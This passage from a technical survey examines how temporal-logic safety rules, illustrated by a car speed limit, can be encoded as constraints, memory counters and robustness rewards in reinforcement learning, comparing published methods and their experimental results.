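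γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ < γ⁴ + γ¹¹ < γ³ + γ⁹

The first gap equals (1 − γ)(γ⁴ − γ¹⁰) and the second equals γ³(1 − γ) + γ⁹(1 − γ²), and both are positive. So the cost of 3+6+3 always lies between the costs of two trips that keep the rule, or equals them. Any minimum or maximum cost that allows both of those trips also allows 3+6+3.

One loophole is left, which is to let the cost depend on the step number. The designer could then set K + 1 budgets, one for each stretch of six readings that starts between steps 0 and K, and allow at most five speeding readings in each. These budgets would sort individual trips correctly. However, a CMDP budget limits the average over trips, and averages hide the difference between these two policies:

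- Policy P repeats a cycle of five readings at 31 and one at 29.
- Policy Q repeats a cycle of six readings at 31, one at 29, four at 31 and one at 29.

Policies P and Q both start at a random point in their cycle. At any step, under either policy, the car is at 29 with probability 1/6. The next step is "up" with probability 1/6, "down" with probability 1/6 and "hold" with probability 2/3. Every cost function therefore gives P and Q the same expected cost, even if it depends on the step number. But P never breaks the speed rule, while Q breaks it on every trip if K is at least 11.

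*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives the general condition under which budgets can allow a finite set of good policies and rule out a finite set of bad ones. The condition depends on each policy's visit frequencies, meaning how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Suitable budgets exist exactly when no bad policy's visit frequencies are a weighted average of those of the good policies. Since P and Q have identical frequencies, no budget can rule out Q and allow P.

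Miura also shows that budgets are always enough when every policy is deterministic and chooses its action from the current state alone, provided that no good policy has the same visit frequencies as a bad one. This result doesn't help with the speed rule, because a deterministic policy that sees only the speed does the same thing every time the speed is 31. It either brakes at once or holds forever, so it can't produce any of the trips above.

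### The same limit for rewards

The car example is one case of a known limit on Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) covers three ways of specifying a task, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each, it gives an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express.

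Their proof needs only two states, visited one after the other, and two actions, a and b. The task is to use each action once, so "a then b" and "b then a" are good, while "a then a" and "b then b" are bad. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards in the two states. The returns of the good trajectories add up to

r₁(a) + γr₂(b) + r₁(b) + γr₂(a)

and the returns of the bad ones add up to the same four terms in a different order. The good trajectories therefore can't both score higher than both bad ones. As in the speeding example, the good and bad trajectories consist of the same pieces, and the reward only sees the pieces. Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

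Tasks that no Markov reward can express are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues tested many settings, usually with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked which sets a Markov reward could express. Nearly every setting had some sets that no Markov reward could express, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

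All of these results take the state as given. Abel and colleagues assume that the designer receives an environment whose states are already fixed, but they note that letting rewards depend on history raises the question of whether the state should change too. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that Abel and coauthors later showed that a simple way of constructing states resolves the counterexample. This could work because, if the state in the two-action task records the first action, the reward for the second can depend on it. Similarly, the grid robot needs to remember only its first direction.

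### Adding a counter

For the speed rule, the missing information is the number of consecutive readings above L, up to and including the present one. Call this counter n. It starts at 1 if the first reading is above L and at 0 otherwise, and after that it follows three rules:

- If n is already 6, it stays at 6.
- If n is below 6 and the next reading is above L, n goes up by 1.
- If n is below 6 and the next reading is at or below L, n returns to 0.

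The augmented state is the pair (s, n). It still has the Markov property, because the new value of the counter depends only on the old value and the next speed. The speed rule now becomes a limit on each state:

n ≤ 5 at every step from 0 to K + 5

This condition is equivalent to φ, even at the end of the trip. The rule doesn't cover a run that starts at step K + 1, and such a run has only five readings by step K + 5, so the counter can't reach 6.

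The two cars at 31 m/s are now in different states, one with n = 1 and the other with n = 5, so a policy can hold speed in one and brake in the other. The counter never goes above 5 in trip 5+5, but it reaches 6 in trips 4+6 and 6+4.

The counter multiplies the number of states by seven, so a grid of 10,000 states becomes one of 70,000. Recording whether each of the last five readings was above the limit would multiply it by 32, and most of that detail would be useless because any speeding before the latest legal reading no longer matters.

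As with the stationary lorry, a violation can already be unavoidable while the car is within the new limit. If the car can lose 8 m/s per step, then at 45 m/s it can still keep the rule with n = 4, by braking to 37 and then 29 m/s, but not with n = 5. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) calls a state "realizable" if some policy can satisfy all the constraints from there on. The paper does a similar conversion for safe-PCTL, a logic for requirements on probabilities, and shows that satisfying a formula is equivalent to satisfying local constraints in an augmented MDP. That MDP has infinitely many states because its memory includes numbers between 0 and 1, whereas the memory for the speed rule needs only seven values.

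### An idea from 1996

The idea of adding memory to the state is older than signal temporal logic. In 1996, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, studied planning problems in which the reward depends on history. In one example, a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it within the last k steps. They wrote such rewards in a temporal logic that refers to the past, reasoning that an agent should be rewarded for what has already happened. The speed rule can also be written this way, as a penalty at any step where the current reading and the previous five are all above L.

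One algorithm for rewards that depend on history labels each state with the relevant part of that history. The result is an ordinary MDP with Markov rewards, and an agent that follows an optimal policy for it also behaves optimally in the original problem. In one example, the reward depends on one condition holding now and another having held two steps ago, and the algorithm expands four states to twelve.

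Bacchus and colleagues show that the number of memory labels per state can be exponential in the length of the formulas. A reward for something that was true exactly n steps ago needs 2ⁿ labels, because each of the last n readings will matter at some later step. The speed rule needs far fewer labels because every legal reading resets the count.

Researchers still use the same approach. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines, a popular way to write history-dependent rewards, as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again, so standard algorithms work. The counter is also a simple automaton, which moves among a fixed set of internal states as it reads its input. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) notes that combining an MDP with a deterministic automaton is a standard technique for checking probabilistic systems.

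### Turning the chance of a violation into a budget

The limit n ≤ 5 tolerates no violations at all. If the designer can accept a small probability δ of breaking the rule, the counter also makes an exact budget possible. Charge a cost of 1 when the counter first reaches 6, charge nothing otherwise, and don't discount the cost. Because the counter stays at 6, no trip pays twice. The total cost of a trip is 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, so

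E[ Σₜ cost ] = 1 × P(φ is false) + 0 × P(φ is true) = P(φ is false)

Keeping the expected cost at or below δ is therefore the same as keeping the satisfaction probability at or above 1 − δ. The problem is now an ordinary CMDP on the augmented state. Policies P and Q, which no budget could separate before, now have expected costs of 0 and 1.

The budget is exact because the cost is incurred only once. If it were incurred at every step where the last six readings were all above L, a run of nine readings above L would have a cost of 4, and the budget would again be too strict, as it is with Boole's inequality. A budget of zero no longer bans all speeding, because bursts of up to five readings incur no cost.

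Discounting would invalidate the result because late violations would count for too little. With γ = 0.99, for example, a budget of 0.01 could permit violations in about 7% of trips if they all came at step 200. A designer who has to discount could shrink the budget to γᴷ⁺⁵δ, which always keeps the probability of a violation below δ but is stricter than necessary when violations come early.

The budget also gives a policy rewarded for distance no reason to slow down for the rest of the trip once the counter reaches 6, because more speeding uses up no more of the budget. The policy may even earn more reward by deliberately breaking the rule on some trips, as *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* found for chance constraints. Stopping the car's reward once the counter reaches 6 would weaken this incentive, but breaking the rule just before the end of a trip could still increase the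 total reward.

### Other constraints that need memory

A joint chance constraint has the same difficulty, because whether a run ever left the safe set depends on every state in it. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* shows that adding one yes-or-no variable, which records whether the agent has ever left the safe set, is enough to turn the problem into a CMDP. In the speed rule, the counter value 6 plays that role. The values from 0 to 5 are also needed, because a reading of 31 is neither safe nor unsafe on its own. The paper's own method minimises cost over safe runs only, so it must also store the cost accumulated so far, because whether a run will count is not known until the run ends. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) similarly turns the problem of reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states into a CMDP with finitely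 many states.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, use memory to limit the worst moment of a run. They add the highest cost so far, M, to the state and charge only for increases in it:

D = max(c − M, 0)

If the cost is the speed above 30 m/s and takes the values 0, 1, 3, 2 and 4, its running maximum increases by 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1. These increases add up to the maximum, 4. As with the cost of reaching 6, this works only without discounting.

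Zhao and colleagues want the limit to hold in individual runs instead of on average. They can't guarantee this for every run in a random environment, so they limit the mean of the maximum plus k times the maximum's variance. For example, if the variance is at least 1 and k = 3, at least 90% of runs stay within the limit. *MDPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same memory to train robot hands, alongside an ordinary budget on total cost. For the maximum, it limits only the mean, so low maximums in some runs can still offset a high one in another.

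Memory helps only if it stores what the rule depends on. Trips 5+5, 4+6 and 6+4 all have a highest speed of 31 and ten speeding readings in total, so they can't be told apart by remembering the highest speed or the total.

Wachi and colleagues exclude rules written in temporal logic from the framework in their survey of constraint types. With the counter, however, the speed rule fits two of the types they cover: a limit that must hold at every step and a budget on expected cost.

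### Why not put everything into the reward?

Since the counter turns a violation into an ordinary cost, one could subtract that cost from the reward and drop the constraint. However, *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) attributes much of the popularity of Markov rewards to how well they fit existing algorithms, which has little to do with how many goals they can express.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single Markov reward usually cannot express the task "maximise one reward while keeping another above a threshold" if it has to rank all policies correctly. There are a few trivial exceptions, such as when every policy meets the threshold. They also prove that if any single Markov reward gives the right ranking, some weighted sum of the two original rewards does too, so it is enough to check weighted sums.

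Suppose the car may break the speed rule in at most 1% of trips, and compare three policies:

| Policy | Average distance (km) | Trips that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 0% |
| Brisk | 101 | 1% |
| Reckless | 130 | 2% |

The right order, from best to worst, is brisk, cautious, reckless, because the reckless policy is over the limit. If each policy's score is its distance minus λ times its probability of breaking the rule, no value of λ gives this order, because brisk beats cautious only if λ is below 100 and cautious beats reckless only if λ is above 1,500.

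Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones that training does produce. The obstacle would be smaller if only the best policy mattered, because for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes it optimal. But the designer would have to know which policy to aim for, and the best policy under a budget sometimes has to choose its actions at random.

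## How is the margin of satisfaction measured?

Two trips can both keep the speed rule while one of them keeps it only narrowly. Robustness measures the margin by which a trip satisfies or violates a formula. It is positive when the trip satisfies the formula and negative when the trip violates it. For the speed rule, it is in metres per second. Many methods for training agents on signal temporal logic use robustness as the reward, so its definition affects what the agents learn.

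### Turning a formula into a number

Fainekos and Pappas (2009) start *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* from a requirement with the same form as the speed rule: if a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. They show two signals that meet this requirement, but one fails it when they add a little noise. They define a measure for metric temporal logic that distinguishes the two signals. Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler published a version for signal temporal logic in 2010. Singh and Saha (2025) call that version the classical one in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*.

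The definition follows the grammar of the logic. Write ρ(ψ, t) for the robustness of a formula ψ at step t:

- ρ(v ≤ c, t) = c − vₜ
- ρ(¬ψ, t) = −ρ(ψ, t)
- ρ(ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂, t) = min( ρ(ψ₁, t), ρ(ψ₂, t) )
- ρ(ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂, t) = max( ρ(ψ₁, t), ρ(ψ₂, t) )
- ρ(G[a,b] ψ, t) = the minimum of ρ(ψ, t′) over t′ from t + a to t + b
- ρ(F[a,b] ψ, t) = the maximum of ρ(ψ, t′) over the same steps

The margin of a formula built with "and" or G is the minimum of its parts' margins, because the formula fails if any part fails. For "or" and F, it is the maximum, because only one part needs to hold.

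The condition v > L in the speed rule is redundant for the score too, so the robustness of the whole rule is

ρ(φ) = min over t from 0 to K of [ max over i from 0 to 5 of (L − vₜ₊ᵢ) ]

In words: find the lowest speed in each window of six readings, take the highest of these, and subtract it from 30.

### Scoring eight readings

For example, the speeds might be 28, 31, 33, 34, 32, 31, 29 and 28. With K = 2, there are three windows and the horizon is seven steps, so eight readings are enough.

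| Steps | Readings | Lowest reading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 28, 31, 33, 34, 32, 31 | 28 | 2 |
| 1 to 6 | 31, 33, 34, 32, 31, 29 | 29 | 1 |
| 2 to 7 | 33, 34, 32, 31, 29, 28 | 28 | 2 |

The smallest of the three scores is 1, so the trip satisfies the rule with a margin of 1 m/s. If the reading at step 6 were 30.5 instead of 29, the middle window would no longer contain a legal reading, and its score would fall to 30 − 30.5 = −0.5. The other two windows would still score 2, so the robustness of the trip would be −0.5, meaning that the car broke the rule by 0.5 m/s.

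The peak of 34 does not affect either score. If the car had reached 60 at that step, the scores would still be 1 and −0.5.

### What the number guarantees

Fainekos and Pappas prove that if a signal has robustness ρ, any other signal that differs from it by less than |ρ| at every step gives the formula the same truth value. Suppose the eight speeds come from a speedometer whose error is always less than 1 m/s. The recorded trip has robustness 1, so the true speeds also satisfied the rule. The altered trip has robustness −0.5, so with the same speedometer nobody can be sure that the car broke the rule.

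A score of exactly zero settles nothing in general. Trip A, from the earlier check of two trips, has a reading of exactly 30 in its critical window and scores 0. It satisfies φ, but it would violate a version with v < L in place of v ≤ L, and that version also gives it a score of 0. (Trip B, which broke the rule by one reading, scores −1.)

The true distance to the nearest signal with the opposite truth value can be larger than the score. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal stays at 0 and must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover everything from −2 to 2, so the signal could move by almost 2 without breaking the rule. But its margin within each range is only 1, so the score, which is the larger of the two margins, is also 1. For the speed rule, the score equals the true distance. Breaking the rule requires raising every speed in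 some window above 30, and the window that needs the smallest increase sets the score. Repairing a trip that breaks the rule only requires lowering the slowest reading in each bad window, which never makes another window worse.

The margin accounts for errors in speed but not in timing. In the original trip, the car first speeds at step 1 and returns to 29 m/s at step 6, the last step allowed. One more reading above 30 would break the rule, whether the car slowed to 29 or to 20 m/s. *Temporal* robustness measures how far events could shift in time before the formula's truth value changed. With one reading per step, it changes only in whole steps, so it gives a learner little guidance when it makes a small improvement.

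### One reading decides the score

The minimum and maximum make the score depend on a single reading. In the altered trip, that reading is the 30.5 at step 6, and small changes to any other reading leave the score at −0.5. A learner that lowers the peak from 34 to 31 has made progress, because a slower car needs less braking to get back under the limit in time, but its reward does not change.

The problem also affects whole stretches of a trip. Suppose a trip contains two long bursts, and both score −2 because the car never drops below 32 in either. If the learner fixes one burst completely, the minimum of the two is still −2. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) call this shadowing in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, and other researchers call it masking. It makes exploration harder, since the learner gets no signal from most changes that would help.

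Shadowing gets worse when a formula combines quantities in different units. If the car must also keep a two-second gap, the minimum compares a speed margin in metres per second with a gap margin in metres. When the speed margin is 1, the score is the same whether the gap margin is 5 metres or 40. Singh and Saha see this in their walking robots, where the safety margins vary only within a narrow range and so usually determine the whole formula's score, however fast the robot moves. Rescaling each margin helps, but the designer has to choose the scales.

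In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh say that a single score for a whole run assigns equal credit or blame to every state in it, so they score short stretches of the run instead.

### Smoothing the minimum and maximum

Gradient-based methods improve a trajectory by asking how the score changes when each reading changes slightly. The minimum and maximum have corners where the answer jumps, at points where two readings tie. A common remedy replaces both functions with log-sum-exp approximations:

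max(a₁, …, aₘ) ≈ (1/k) log( Σ exp(k aᵢ) )

min(a₁, …, aₘ) ≈ −(1/k) log( Σ exp(−k aᵢ) )

The constant k is positive, and larger values give a closer fit. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) shows that the approximate maximum is between 0 and (log m)/k above the true maximum, and the approximate minimum is between 0 and (log m)/k below the true minimum. The error is largest when all the inputs are equal.

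In a nested formula the errors add up, as *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) shows. Each maximum can push the score up and each minimum can push it down. For the speed rule with three windows of six readings, the smoothed score ρ̃ satisfies

ρ − (log 3)/k ≤ ρ̃ ≤ ρ + (log 6)/k

With k = 1, the upper error can reach 1.79, which is enough to flip the sign of the score. The altered trip has a true score of −0.5 but gets 0.12, so it appears to satisfy the rule. With k = 5, it gets −0.47. Any k above 3.6 guarantees a negative score for this trip.

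The advantage of a small k is that more readings influence the window's score. In the bad window with k = 1, the reading of 30.5 has 39% of the influence, each reading of 31 has 24%, and the peak of 34 has about 1%. With k = 5, the reading of 30.5 has 86% and the peak has almost none. The designer has to trade accuracy against a more informative gradient.

Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, remove the dangerous error. They keep the log-sum-exp minimum, which errs on the low side, and replace the maximum with a weighted average:

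max(a₁, …, aₘ) ≈ Σ aᵢ exp(k aᵢ) / Σ exp(k aᵢ)

An average can't exceed its largest input, so both approximations are now underestimates, and a positive score proves that the trip satisfies the formula. With k = 1, the bad window scores −0.99, compared with 0.44 under log-sum-exp. But a negative score no longer proves a violation. With both constants at 1, the original trip scores −0.07 even though it satisfies the rule by a margin of 1 metre per second. Raising both constants to 5 brings its score to 1.00.

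Coding errors can be as harmful as approximation errors. In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that their robustness function agrees with the formula's true/false meaning and that the function's derivative is correct. They then generated the working code from the verified definitions.

### Why no measure has every good property

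Varnai and Dimarogonas list three properties a learner would want in the function that scores "and". Its sign should be correct, it should be smooth, and it should return ρ when every input is ρ. They prove that no function has all three.

The proof uses two inputs near zero. If one input is 0 and the other is positive, the score has to be 0, because it must change sign when the first input does. The score is therefore flat along both positive axes from the origin. A smooth function that is flat in both directions is also flat along the diagonal between them, to a first approximation. But if both inputs equal a small number ε, the score should be ε, so it isn't flat along the diagonal.

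Several measures give up different parts of the list.

**Arithmetic-geometric mean robustness (AGM)**, which Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta proposed in 2019, keeps the correct sign. If any input is zero or negative, it averages the inputs after setting the positive ones to zero. Otherwise it adds 1 to each input, takes the geometric mean, and subtracts 1. The score can jump between these two cases. With two inputs, one fixed at 1, it jumps from 0 to 0.41 as the other rises past zero. Averaging also dilutes rare violations, so a single window at −0.5 among a hundred gives a score of −0.005.

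**SoftMax**, Singh and Saha's name for the measure that Varnai and Dimarogonas designed, also keeps the correct sign, and it is smooth except where inputs tie for lowest. It takes a weighted average in which low inputs count most. The score can fall when an input rises. For example, with one input fixed at −1 and the constant Varnai and Dimarogonas used, raising the other input from −1 to −0.6 lifts the score from −1 to −0.92, but raising it further to 1 brings the score back to almost −1. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that any measure with all the properties they aim for must behave this way.

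**Smoothened-Summation-Subtraction (SSS)**, from Singh and Saha, gives up the correct sign. It adds up the n inputs, subtracts a penalty that grows with the gap δ between the largest and the smallest, and divides by n:

( Σ aᵢ − δ · erf(0.3 δ) ) / n

Here erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. The table shows the result of applying each measure's "and" to the ordinary window scores of the altered trip, which are 2, −0.5 and 2. "Partial progress" means that when all inputs are equal, raising any one of them raises the score.

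| Measure | Score | Correct sign | Smooth | Rewards partial progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary minimum | −0.50 | yes | no | no |
| Log-sum-exp, k = 1 | −0.65 | not guaranteed | yes | yes |
| Log-sum-exp with averaged maximum, k = 1 | −0.65 | when positive | yes | yes |
| AGM | −0.17 | yes | no | yes |
| SoftMax | −0.50 | yes | except at ties | yes |
| SSS | +0.57 | not guaranteed | yes | yes |

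SSS gives a positive score to a trip that breaks the rule, because two good windows outweigh a bad one. Singh and Saha argue that this doesn't matter for a reward, since a reward only needs to rank better behaviour higher, and a learner can still learn good behaviour from a formula that is too strict to satisfy. This is a fair defence of SSS as a training signal, but SSS would be a poor test of whether a car had kept the rule, and they use the ordinary measure to evaluate their own controllers.

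Unlike the table here, their comparison of properties lists log-sum-exp as staying between its smallest and largest inputs and as not rewarding partial progress. The formula contradicts both claims. With k = 1, two inputs of 1 give a score of 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.31, which is below both inputs, and raising either input raises the score.

### Which measure trains better controllers?

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested three measures on a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two nearby regions, each at least once every four seconds. One possible route was too fast for the robot's motors. They ran the learning algorithm 25 times in each setting, with no, weak or strong initial guidance towards a feasible route. With guidance, both the ordinary measure and SoftMax found a feasible route every time, and SoftMax found it 20–25% faster. Without guidance, the ordinary measure succeeded in 84% of runs, SoftMax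 in 60% and AGM in 48%. A more informative reward sped up learning but also led it towards the infeasible route more often.

Singh and Saha ran a larger comparison on six simulated robots that are standard tests in reinforcement learning. They wrote a formula for each robot. The one for Hopper, a one-legged robot, requires it to exceed a speed of 0.5 at some point within 15 steps, and to keep its height above 0.7 and its angle within bounds for 20 steps. The other formulas also combine progress with safety, except HalfCheetah's, which has no safety part. They trained controllers with the same learning algorithm, using each of five measures as the reward, and tested each one on 100 runs. The table gives the average distance covered, with the number of safe runs in brackets.

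| Robot | Ordinary | AGM | Log-sum-exp | SoftMax | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 307.7 | 406.3 | 111.9 | 471.3 | 541.9 |
| Hopper | 12.1 (99) | 12.7 (0) | 0.0 (0) | 14.0 (100) | 17.3 (100) |
| Ant | 35.0 (99) | 40.0 (100) | 0.3 (100) | 38.6 (100) | 85.0 (100) |
| Walker | 8.6 (99) | −0.1 (0) | −0.1 (0) | −4.5 (94) | 18.7 (100) |
| Swimmer | −1.6 (100) | 0.8 (100) | 0.3 (100) | 0.1 (3) | 7.2 (99) |
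| Humanoid | 6.7 (99) | 18.4 (100) | 2.3 (100) | 7.9 (100) | 26.8 (100) |

SSS covered the most distance with every robot. It was hardly any safer than the ordinary measure, which kept at least 99% of runs safe throughout. Some of the perfect safety scores mean little, because a robot that barely moves is unlikely to fall.

The comparison also favours SSS in some ways. Singh and Saha tuned its constants on these robots but took those of the other measures from earlier papers. Log-sum-exp had k = 1, which for a 20-step window of 21 readings allows an error of log 21 ≈ 3.0, several times larger than the margins in Hopper's formula. Its poor results may therefore be due more to the constant than to the method. The 100 runs test a trained controller, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. That variation could be large. In a separate test of longer training,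 the paper gives the distance for HalfCheetah with SSS after a million steps as 416 rather than 542, which is less than SoftMax achieved.

### A high average can hide frequent violations

Singh and Saha calculate the average margin by averaging the ordinary robustness over all the steps of a run, but a run counts as safe only if the safety margin is positive at every step. A robot that does badly only briefly can therefore have a high average margin and still fail. On Hopper, the AGM controller has an average margin of 0.58, not far below the SSS controller's 0.69, yet none of the AGM controller's 100 runs was safe.

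Averaging over trips causes the same trouble, even when the score of each trip is exact. Compare two policies for the car:

| Policy | Robustness of its trips | Average robustness | Trips that keep the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 in every trip | 0.5 | 100% |
| Erratic | 10 in four trips out of ten, −1 in the other six | 3.4 | 40% |

An agent that maximises expected robustness prefers the erratic policy, because a wide margin in one trip makes up for a violation in another, just as clean trips made up for a bad one under a cost budget. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, therefore maximise the satisfaction probability instead, and report robustness as a second measure.

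The average does give some information about that probability, but very little. Speed can't be negative, so the speed rule's robustness is at most 30, and trips that break the rule contribute nothing positive to the average. Therefore

E[ρ(φ)] ≤ 30 × P(φ is true)

An average margin of 3.4 guarantees only that at least 11% of trips keep the rule. To guarantee 99% this way, the average would have to be 29.7, which the car could reach only by almost stopping at least once in every six readings.

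Satisfaction probability has the opposite weakness. It treats a trip that misses by 0.5 m/s the same as one that misses by 20 m/s, so early in training, when nearly every trip fails, it may not show which failures were closer to success. Bozkurt and colleagues recover some of the margin by evaluating each inequality as if the reading were noisy. A speed just under the limit then satisfies v ≤ L with a probability only slightly above one half, which rises smoothly as the car slows.

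## How can a learning agent remember what the rule depends on?

For the speed rule, the agent only needs to remember how many consecutive readings have been above 30 m/s. The proof of this covers only that formula, so a designer with a different formula would need a different proof. Several methods instead build the memory directly from the formula, but they differ greatly in the resources they require.

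### Storing the last six states

The most direct method is to keep the recent past. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, take a formula of the form G[0,K] ψ or F[0,K] ψ and extend the state with enough earlier states to judge ψ. If Δt is the length of a step, the extended state holds

τ = ⌈hrz(ψ)/Δt⌉ + 1

ordinary states, including the present one (the half-brackets mean rounding up). The result is a τ-MDP. In the short form of the speed rule, G[0,K] F[0,5](v ≤ L), the inner formula has a horizon of 5, so τ = 6.

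At each step, the stack adds the newest state and drops the oldest. The formula depends on future states, but the stack holds only the current state and past ones, so each verdict comes five steps late. At step 9, for example, the stack holds the states from steps 4 to 9, which are needed to decide whether F[0,5](v ≤ L) was true at step 4.

The drawback is that if the original MDP has m states, the τ-MDP can have up to m^τ, so a grid of 10,000 states can become 10²⁴. Most of these histories are impossible, because a car cannot jump from one end of the road to the other, but if each state has just five possible successors, 10,000 × 5⁵ ≈ 31 million histories remain. The counter needs 70,000 states. The difference matters because Aksaray and colleagues use Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for every state-action pair and has to try each pair many times.

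*Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rewards agents for trajectories that would still satisfy the formula if events shifted in time. Allowing for this shift adds δ steps of history to the stack.

In one of the experiments by Aksaray and colleagues, an agent on a board of 16 squares had to visit each of two regions at least once in every three consecutive steps. The board allows 676 of the 4,096 conceivable three-step histories. After 2,000 training episodes, the agent satisfied the formula in 73% of test runs when its reward depended only on satisfaction, and in 94% when it depended on robustness. Aksaray and colleagues attribute the gap to the partial credit that robustness gives for near misses. The learning rate may also have contributed. They give it as 0.95ᵏ in episode k, which is below 0.00004 after 200 episodes,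 so the agent would have learned almost nothing in the remaining 1,800. The gap may therefore reflect how quickly an agent learns from each reward rather than how well it can eventually perform.

A stack of past states also omits the time left, which affects the best action. An agent that must reach a region by step T and is still outside it should head straight there at step T − 1 but has time for a detour at step 0. Aksaray and colleagues leave time out of the policy to keep the problem manageable. For the speed rule, this sacrifices some reward but no safety, because the rule doesn't restrict a burst that starts after step K, and a car that doesn't know the step number can't take advantage of that.

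### One number for each window

Most of the stack is irrelevant to the rule. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* replaces the stack with one number, called a flag, for each inner F or G. For the speed rule, the flag is 1 just after a legal reading and falls by 1/5 with each reading above L, until it reaches 0. The flag covers only the readings before the present one, so the car has broken the rule when the flag is 0 and the present reading is also above L. For an inner G, the flag instead rises while the condition holds and drops to 0 when it fails.

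The flag has six possible values, so the grid grows from 10,000 states to 60,000. The printed update rule has two errors, so it is safer to derive the rule again than to copy it. It swaps the minimum and the maximum, and it tests the new state, whereas the surrounding definition tests the old one. The second error would make the flag reach 0 one reading early and cut the permitted burst from five readings to four.

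The paper compared flags with stacks on a board of 36 squares, again with two regions to visit repeatedly. With a window of F[0,5], each half of the formula has the same structure as the speed rule, with "the agent is in the region" replacing "the speed is legal".

| States in the stack (τ) | Training time with flags | Training time with a stack | Table entries with flags | Table entries with a stack |
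|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 min | 21 min | 2,916 | about 17,000 |
| 5 | 18 min | 290 min | 8,100 | about 1 million |
| 6 | 24 min | out of memory | 11,664 | about 8.1 million |

The comparison is fair because the stacks already exclude impossible histories. But the flags' sizes multiply, so ten windows of six readings each would multiply the number of states by 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.

A table is no use when speed and position are continuous. Ikemoto and Ushio therefore feed the flags to a neural network, shifted so that they lie between −1/2 and 1/2. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2021), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes*, keep a table but use a whole-number countdown. For the speed rule, both are the counter in other units:

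| Consecutive readings above L | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (Kalagarla and colleagues) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Flag (Ikemoto and Ushio) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | −1/6 | −1/3 | −1/2 |

Ikemoto and Ushio also tested how much the flags affect a network's learning. Their simulated two-wheeled robot had to visit each of two regions at least once in every 100 consecutive steps, for about 1,000 steps. Its state is three numbers, two for position and one for direction, so a stack of 100 states gives the network 300 inputs. With flags, the network needs only five inputs, three for the current state and one flag for each region. They trained the robot ten times each way, for 600,000 steps. With five inputs, the robot learned to satisfy the constraint they had set, but with 300 it made no progress on the part of its reward that came from the formula.

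The 300 numbers include everything needed to calculate the two flags, so the agent had enough information but didn't learn which parts of the history mattered. The experiment doesn't show that a larger network or a longer run would also have failed, since both versions used the same network, with two hidden layers of 256 units.

### Windows that end at different times

Flags are enough only under a condition on the time bounds. Suppose the car must, at every step, either return to 30 m/s within five steps or restore a two-second gap within seven:

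G[0,K]( F[0,5](v ≤ 30) ∨ F[0,7](g − 2v ≥ 0) )

The agent can't judge the requirement for step 0 until step 7, although the speed part was settled at step 5. At step 8, it judges the requirement for step 1, whose speed window ends at step 6. The agent must have stored the reading from step 6 separately, because that reading is no longer the present state and was not part of the old flag.

Ikemoto and Ushio give a general rule for storage. If the latest and earliest end points of the inner windows differ by d steps, the flags are sufficient when d is 0 or 1. Otherwise the agent also needs the previous d − 1 states. In the example d is 2, so one earlier state is enough. With windows ending at 5 and 50, the agent would need 44 earlier states and lose much of the saving. Kalagarla and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all inner windows have the same length.

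The designer could also avoid it if the two parts were joined by "and", because requiring both at every step is the same as having two separate rules, each with its own flag and timing. A rule with "or" can't be split this way, since the car may meet the speed part at one step and the gap part at the next.

How the designer writes the rule also matters. In the long form of the speed rule, v > L → F[0,5](v ≤ L), the condition v > L concerns only the present step, so its window ends at 0 and d is 5. The recipe, applied mechanically, would then add the previous four states. The short form has a single window, and one flag is enough.

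### Remembering that the rule is already broken

A flag does not keep a record of past violations. After six readings above 30, it is at its lowest value, but the next legal reading returns it to its highest value, as if the car had never broken the rule.

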